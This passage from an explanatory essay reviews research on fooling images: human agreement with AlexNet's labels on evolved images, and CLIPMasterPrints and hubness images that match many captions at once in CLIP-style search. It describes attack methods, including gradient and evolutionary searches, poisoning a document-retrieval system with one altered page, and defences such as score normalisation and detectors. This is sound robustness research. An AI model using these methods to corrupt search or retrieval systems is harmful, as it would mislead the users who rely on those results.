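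The drop from 94% to 71% is larger than it sounds, because about half the images would have come out above chance if everyone had guessed. The first result is therefore 44 points better than guessing, and the second is only 21 points better. The drop also appears in people's average choices. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the original data that people picked AlexNet's first choice over its second 61.6% of the time. That is the rate expected if they knew the answer for 23% of the images and guessed on the rest. When the alternative was a random label, the share of known answers calculated the same way is 48%.

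So people lose roughly half their advantage when the other label also fits the picture. A golden curve rules out a pinwheel but not a pretzel. The visible content narrows the choice to a group of labels but helps only a little in choosing among them. AlexNet generally gives its first choice a probability above 99%, and it separates bagel from pretzel almost completely in an image where people find them hard to tell apart.

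Much of what decides between such labels must be either invisible or unimportant to people. They do pick up on some of it, because they still beat chance. However, the labels in each pair aren't necessarily siblings, and Zhou and Firestone don't report how many second choices shared a parent category with the first.

People kept some of their advantage over guessing when they had more labels to choose from. With all 48 labels on the screen, AlexNet's label was among people's five most popular answers for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected from guessing. The results were similar when Zhou and Firestone left the machine out of the instructions and asked people what the picture was.

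Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of these images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog. AlexNet's output can't show this difference because it has no option for "none of these". On this view, a person and AlexNet may respond to the same orange curve, and the result is strange only because AlexNet has to label it a bagel.

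### Harder labels and different images

Dujmović and colleagues objected first to how Zhou and Firestone had measured agreement. In the 48-label experiment, a person who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it, and so did half of those who matched on one. On this measure, about 88% of people agreed with AlexNet. They calculated that 45% would have agreed if everyone had chosen labels at random.

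The average person matched AlexNet's label on 10.1% of the images, compared with 2.1% expected from guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of the experiment matched it on half the images or more. Much of the agreement came from a few images, such as one labelled "chainlink fence" that looks like a chainlink fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

Both descriptions of the data are correct, because people's answers do give some information about AlexNet's labels, but only a little. That limit matters more for sibling classes. If people can only weakly distinguish the images AlexNet labels as bagels from those it labels as pinwheels, they have little chance of distinguishing images it labels as different lizards.

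Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, each with about 200 people.

| What they compared | Choice offered | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels; labels that share a visible feature | 4 labels | 49.8%; 28.5% | 25% |
| The most and least typical-looking image for each class | 4 labels | well above chance; below chance | 25% |
| ImageNet images; digit images | 10 labels | 26%; near chance | 10% |
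| New static images made with gradients | 3 images | at chance | 33.3% |
| Images that fool many networks, with random labels; with labels that share a visible feature | 4 labels | above chance; below chance | 25% |

Dujmović and colleagues' first experiment extended Zhou and Firestone's comparison of first and second choices. They pointed out that AlexNet's second choice isn't necessarily the label people would find most tempting, so they picked ten of the 48 images and looked for labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, AlexNet labels a fluorescent orange curve a volcano, and the alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp. With these harder labels, people's agreement with AlexNet fell from 24.8 points above chance to 3.5, about 86% closer to chance.

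These rivals were chosen because they were hard, so 28.5% is close to a worst case and is weak evidence about a typical pair of labels. But AlexNet had all of these rivals among its 1,000 classes and still gave its own label more than 99% confidence. If it relied mainly on the features that people notice, the same rivals should have lowered that confidence.

The second experiment bears most directly on repeated runs. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class, and 100 people picked the one most like the class and the one least like it. Another group then chose labels for the most typical images and did far better than chance. A third group labelled the least typical ones and did worse than chance, meaning that they tended towards wrong labels because of what they saw in the images. AlexNet was equally confident about both sets. Separate runs can therefore produce images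 that differ greatly in how much they look like a penguin but have the same score for penguin.

This weakens the idea that visible traces of the target explain the score. The baseball image does contain red stitching, but another image can score as high for its class without any feature that people associate with that class. In the more extreme case of the static images, people saw three at a time next to photographs of a target class and couldn't pick the right one more often than chance for any class. In a similar task with eight evolved static images, Zhou and Firestone's participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Evolution with random mutations may leave faint visible traces of the target that aren't needed when images are made with gradients.

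The last experiment used both other networks and people. From 10,000 images produced by ten runs of the evolutionary search, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 that at least nine out of ten networks put in the same class with high confidence. People did no better on these images than on the earlier ones, though they should have if the networks agreed because of visible content that people also use. When the labels shared a visible feature, people scored slightly below chance.

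The selection process favoured this result, because the authors first removed any image that was a recognisable picture of its class. Even so, networks could agree with one another about an image when people did not agree with them. The images may therefore contain features that many networks learn from ImageNet but that people miss or ignore, which would be neither quirks of one network nor content that anyone can see. Such features could account for most of the 64.4% match between two AlexNets.

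Borji found a similar gap with his altered photographs. A separately trained network recognised 48.5% of the most heavily altered small photographs, while the network they were made for recognised all of them. A pilot with only five participants had a similar result. The pilot tested altered photographs, not evolved images, so it supports the general finding of Dujmović and colleagues but doesn't repeat their experiments.

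### Brief glimpses, and what people would need to judge siblings

Image alterations designed to fool networks can also shift people's answers under time pressure. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does. They showed the results to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds. In one condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, a picture of an airplane might be altered towards "dog" when the only choices were dog and cat. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance.

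The alterations were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled. But the experiment shows that a pattern selected to work on many networks can carry some meaning for people, whereas the 20 images in the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues mostly didn't. The two studies differ in viewing time, the kind of picture and the blurring layer, any of which could explain the different results.

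None of this work tested people on closely related classes. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet's narrow classes into broad ones such as dog and snake, because a typical person may not know what a Chesapeake Bay retriever is. Dujmović and colleagues avoided alternative labels that were close in meaning, so the choices for the baseball image included parallel bars but not basketball.

If the test asked people to match images to names, anyone who had never heard of an agama could only guess. Showing example photographs might solve this. Zhou and Firestone did so in their experiment with static images, placing five photographs of the target class next to each label. People could see photographs of agamas together with the three lizard champions from one run, and choose the champion that matches. If they were right only a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing, while a second AlexNet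 gave all three images their original labels, then both networks would be telling the species apart by features that people overlook.

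## Images built to fool many labels at once

A softmax can give high confidence to only one label per image because the labels compete for probability. A model that scores each label separately doesn't have this limit. The simplest way to do this is to give each label its own sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the label's logit. A logit of 4.6 then gives 99% whatever the other labels get, so three lizard labels with logits of 4.6 would each get 99%.

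CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also scores each label separately. One of its two networks turns an image x into a list of numbers g(x), called an embedding. The other turns a caption c into an embedding f(c) of the same length. The score is the cosine between them:

s(x, c) = g(x)·f(c) / (|g(x)| × |f(c)|)

An image's score for "agama" doesn't depend on its score for "whiptail". People who use CLIP as a classifier normally apply a softmax to the cosines for a list of captions, so a higher probability for one caption leaves less for the others. An image search, however, ranks images by their scores for a single caption. An image fools the search if it scores higher than the real pictures of what the caption describes, and it can do this for many captions at once. In the 2014 experiment, a label had to score higher than the other labels for the same image.

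### Ten titles and one image

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, built images of this kind. For a set of target captions c_1 to c_n, they looked for the image that minimises

L(x) = −min over k of s(x, c_k)

Each step improves the image's match with the caption it currently matches worst. The average match was not used because an image could raise it by matching a few captions very well while matching the rest poorly.

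They tried three search methods. Gradient descent starts from a random image and adjusts the pixels for 1,000 steps, producing an image that looks like noise. Projected gradient descent also takes 1,000 steps, but starts from an existing picture and keeps every pixel value within 15 of the original on the 256-level scale. The result still resembles the picture, with some visible artefacts. A limit of 10 or less gave poor results.

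The third method needs CLIP's scores but not its weights. An evolutionary algorithm evolves lists of 7,056 numbers, and part of the image generator Stable Diffusion turns each list into an image. The algorithm ran for 18,000 iterations with about 31 candidates each, so CLIP scored roughly 558,000 images.

The first targets were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica".

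| Image | Scores on the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Each painting, on its own title | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Each painting, on the other nine titles | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient descent | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| Evolution | 0.32 to 0.38 |

These scores are cosine similarities, so 0.54 doesn't mean 54% confidence. CLIP gives a well-matched image and caption only about 0.3. Both gradient images scored higher on every painting's title than the painting itself did. The evolved image also outscored nine of the paintings, but tied with "Las Meninas" to two decimal places.

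A softmax over the titles would give different results from a search. CLIP first multiplies the cosines by a scale factor, which is about 100 in the released models. The "Mona Lisa" painting's cosine is 0.13 higher for its own title than for any other, or 13 after scaling, so it would get more than 99.99% for that title. The gradient descent image outscores all ten paintings in a search, but it would get only about 7% to 18% for each title. The evolved image can also match all ten titles in a search, but its lead of 0.05 for the "Mona Lisa" would be enough to give that title about 95% in a classifier.

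The whole pattern in such an image contributes to the scores for all ten titles; the image is not a collage with a patch for each painting. Freiberger and colleagues tested this by blurring one square of the image at a time. Blurring any part lowered the scores for the targeted titles by between 0.1 and 0.2, and no region was tied to one title in particular.

### From 25 classes to 1,000

With 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes as targets, the gradient descent image scored higher than all but one of the 1,250 validation photographs (50 per class) on their own labels, or 99.92% of them. Three photographs scored higher than the projected gradient descent image, and 26 scored higher than the evolved image.

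Adding target classes slowly lowered the average score, which dipped at 50 classes, rose slightly at 75 and dipped again at 100. Freiberger and colleagues then used projected gradient descent to make ten images for each of several larger sets of classes. Even the images for all 1,000 classes scored about as well as most ImageNet photographs did on their own labels, or better.

The images also scored well on untargeted labels. On the 975 classes left out of the 25-class test, the images from the two gradient methods outscored about 87% and 89% of the photographs, and the evolved image outscored 74%. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that this happened because many ImageNet classes are related in meaning.

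That can't be the whole explanation. A random set of 25 classes would contain about three dogs and probably no lizard, so many of the other 975 classes would have no close relative among the targets. An image that scores higher than most photographs across so many classes may be close to captions in general.

A narrower test used the subterms of "dog", "vegetable", "motor vehicle" and "musical instrument". For each word, the search targeted half the subterms, and the resulting image usually scored only slightly lower on the other half. This looks more like an effect that spreads between related labels, but Freiberger and colleagues compare each image only with subterms of its own word. If the dog image scored just as well on vegetables, the result would have little to do with dogs.

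In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), Zhang, Suya and colleagues optimised images for narrow groups of captions and checked how often searches for unrelated captions returned those images. Images built for clusters of captions with similar meanings ranked first for 100% of the captions in their cluster, but for only 8.6% of captions overall. When the target captions shared a word but not necessarily a subject, the images ranked first for 28.6% of them and for 0.2% of captions overall. An image can therefore match one subject without matching everything, and a closely related group is easier to match than a looser one. The experiment doesn't show that the match extends to new captions, because the captions used to test each group's match were also used to build the images.

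### Why so many captions are within reach

Some geometry explains how one image can match so many captions. Scale n caption embeddings to length 1 and take their average. An image's mean cosine with the n captions is highest when its embedding points the same way as that average. If two different captions have an average cosine of c, the highest possible mean is

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c)

If the captions had nothing in common, c would be 0 and the limit would fall to 0.32 for ten captions and 0.03 for 1,000. But Zhang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.219 between captions in ImageBind, another model with a shared embedding space. At that value the limit never falls below 0.47, however many captions there are. Photographs and their own captions had an average cosine of only 0.311, so an image could score well above that with many captions at once.

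Zhang and colleagues took 100 random captions, calculated the centre of their embeddings and altered an image until its embedding lay close to that centre, changing each pixel value by at most 16. Such an image had an average cosine similarity of 0.392 with the captions. In a test with 25,000 captions, it was the top result for more than 21,000 on average. No unaltered photograph was the top result for more than 102.

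In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the ten-painting test with a different objective. They maximised the average score while penalising uneven scores across the titles and pixel values outside a set range. With the range set at 0 to 1, their image averaged nearly 0.66. By the formula, this is possible only if the titles have an average cosine of more than 0.35 with one another. The titles therefore lie fairly close together in CLIP's embedding space, even though the paintings look nothing alike.

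Freiberger and colleagues attribute the weakness to the modality gap, the separation between the region where CLIP places images and the one where it places captions. Because of the gap, even a good photograph scores only about 0.3 on its caption. They argue that an image unlike any photograph can get closer to the captions. Their projected gradient descent image fits this idea. It looks similar to the picture it started from, but the embeddings of the two have a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

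They tested the explanation by moving the image and caption embeddings closer together, halving the distance between their averages. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the images for 25 classes outscored.

| Search method | Original model | Same image after the shift | New image made for the shifted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
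| Evolution | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The old images may fail because they had already crossed part of the gap, so the shift that brings photographs closer to the captions would carry the fooling images past them. The new images are better evidence about the cause because the search could adapt to the shifted model. They did much worse than the originals but still beat about two fifths to two thirds of the photographs, so the gap seems to explain much of the weakness but not all of it.

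In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain why closing the gap need not harm a model. They prove that, under certain conditions, training leaves a constant offset between images and captions, at right angles to the differences among the captions. Moving all the captions along that offset doesn't change which caption is nearest to an image. In their experiments, closing the gap this way left accuracy unchanged and made the models less sensitive to noise in the embeddings and to rephrased text. They didn't test fooling images. Their result would apply to a search only if every image searched had the same offset from the captions, and a fooling image need not have it.

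### Defences and newer models

One defence restores competition between captions. When an image is a frequent top result, the search divides its score for a query by its scores for similar queries in a stored bank. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a general-purpose fooling image came first for 85.1% of captions without this defence and for none with it. Images built for one cluster of captions still came first for 95.3% of their target captions under the defence. An image that matches only a narrow group has few competing captions in the bank, so the division has little effect on its score.

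Freiberger and colleagues also trained CLIP to assign fooling images and noise to a special extra label. This suppressed the images it was trained on, but a new search found others that scored about as well as real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had a similar result with their digit network. A separate detector was 99.01% accurate at recognising images made by projected gradient descent, but its training and test images came from the same method and the same 25 target classes. Chen and colleagues found that their images score much lower in greyscale, and used this drop to detect the images with 91% accuracy.

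The weakness extends beyond the original CLIP models. Freiberger and colleagues made images that clearly outscored ImageNet photographs on two later models, BLIP and SigLIP, the latter trained with a separate sigmoid for each image-caption pair. A version of CLIP with a convolutional image network was somewhat more robust, as the fooling images only matched the photographs' scores.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tried a similar attack on systems that answer questions by searching pictures of document pages. The systems' search models included CLIP and two newer ones designed or adapted for documents, GME-Qwen2-VL and ColPali. The researchers altered one page so that the system would retrieve it for any query and then give a useless answer. This worked when they could calculate gradients through the models under attack, but the systems resisted the universal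 attack when the attacker didn't know which models were in use.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit. Images made on substitute models ranked first for about 76% of captions on two of the four target models, but for 0.2% or less on the other two. Whether an image matches many captions therefore depends partly on the model, just as many labels depended on the model when Nguyen and colleagues moved images between AlexNet and GoogLeNet.

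### What this implies for lizards and toy dogs

If AlexNet scored labels as CLIP does, a high score for the agama would not lower the scores for the whiptail and the Komodo dragon, so the search would do little to make the three champions differ. They might look even more alike than they do in the figure, or one image could be the champion for all three. The dog test also suggests that a pattern developed for a few toy breeds could score well on other breeds without further search.

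The closest thing in AlexNet to a CLIP score is the logit. Suppose three lizard classes have weight vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.25 with one another, the same as eggnog and mixing bowl. By the same formula, a feature vector midway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. If the weight vectors were at right angles, it would still be 0.58. A single image can therefore raise all three logits to between 58% and 71% of what a feature vector of the same length could achieve for one class alone, ignoring the constants. This supports the idea that one design can suit several lizard classes.

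But the analogy doesn't extend to the softmax. For a confident agama label, an image must also have something that favours the agama over the whiptail, and the CLIPMasterPrints objective doesn't reward such a difference. The CLIP experiments can help explain why the champions share a design, but not how AlexNet separates them.

CLIP also learns from language, so it may place two dog captions close together because people use the words in similar ways, even if the breeds look different. AlexNet is trained on photographs and numbered classes, without the class names. The spread between dog captions is therefore weak evidence that AlexNet has learned features that several breeds share.

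### Two detectors, flat scores and shared perturbations

In *Evolving Ambiguous Images*, Machado, Vinhas and colleagues (2015) also used separate scores for two detectors. They evolved images in which one program detected a face and another detected a flower in the same region. Neither detector's score limited the other's, so both could accept the image fully. In some runs, each detected object had to fill at least 80% of the image, which forced the two to overlap almost completely. In others, the minimum was 25%, and more of the results could look like either object to a person.

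Most of the images were ambiguous only to the detectors. A few were also ambiguous to people, and some of these used the same trick as Rubin's vase, a drawing that people can see as a vase or as two faces. These few come closest to what people usually mean by one picture with two labels, because a person can see a reason for each label.

In *Evolutionary algorithms deceive humans and machines at image classification*, Chitic, Leprévost and Bernard used an evolutionary algorithm to alter small photographs so that a ten-class network would give each class a softmax probability close to 10%. Their fitness function penalised both departures from 10% and visible changes to the photograph. They ran the search on one photograph from each class, which took between 142 and 552 generations per photograph. The network gave every class a probability between 7.8% and 12.5% for the altered photographs,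 which still looked much like the originals.

The first labels to gain probability were usually those that already ranked highest for the original photograph, and they typically belonged to the same broad group, animals or objects. In the run that started from a dog, the cat label rose first, at around generation 20, and the horse label followed at around generation 80. A search that lowers the probability of one class is therefore likely to raise a related class first, even when its goal treats all classes alike.

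However, related classes weren't consistently easier to target deliberately. When Chitic and colleagues aimed for 95% confidence in a chosen label, changing the label from one animal to another took an average of 36 generations, compared with 42 for changing it from an animal to an object. With another measure of visible change, the order reversed, with averages of 41 for animal to animal and 38 for animal to object. The number of generations also varied widely within each group.

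Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, searched for a single perturbation that could be added to many photographs and give each one its own chosen label. The same perturbation might make a network label a photograph of a cat as a tree and one of a tortoise as a plane. This differs from one image fooling many labels, because each altered photograph still has only one top label, so the softmax limit still holds. On an ImageNet network, the method succeeded for every photograph in batches of up to about 160, although the perturbations were larger than those in most attacks of this kind.

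Fort uses a simple model to estimate how many regions with a confident label surround each photograph. If a perturbation gave each of n photographs a random label from C classes, the chance of hitting every target would be 1 in C^n, so there must be roughly C^n regions. For 160 photographs and 1,000 classes, that is 10^480 regions. The estimate is crude, since a real network's regions aren't arranged at random.

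Fort's results show that the same perturbation can push different images towards unrelated labels. This could affect the proposed test, which adds the difference between the agama and whiptail champions to a third image. The difference could separate the two lizards in one picture and do something else in another. However, Fort optimised his perturbations to behave this way, and the difference between two evolved champions might be more consistent.

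In another experiment, Fort multiplied a single perturbation by one, two, three, four and five and added each version to the same photograph of an airplane. The network classified the five resulting images under five different labels he had chosen. Images that differ only in the strength of one pattern can therefore have unrelated labels. Three similar lizard champions could differ in the same way, although Fort used gradients to find his perturbation, and evolution would have had to find such a pattern by chance.
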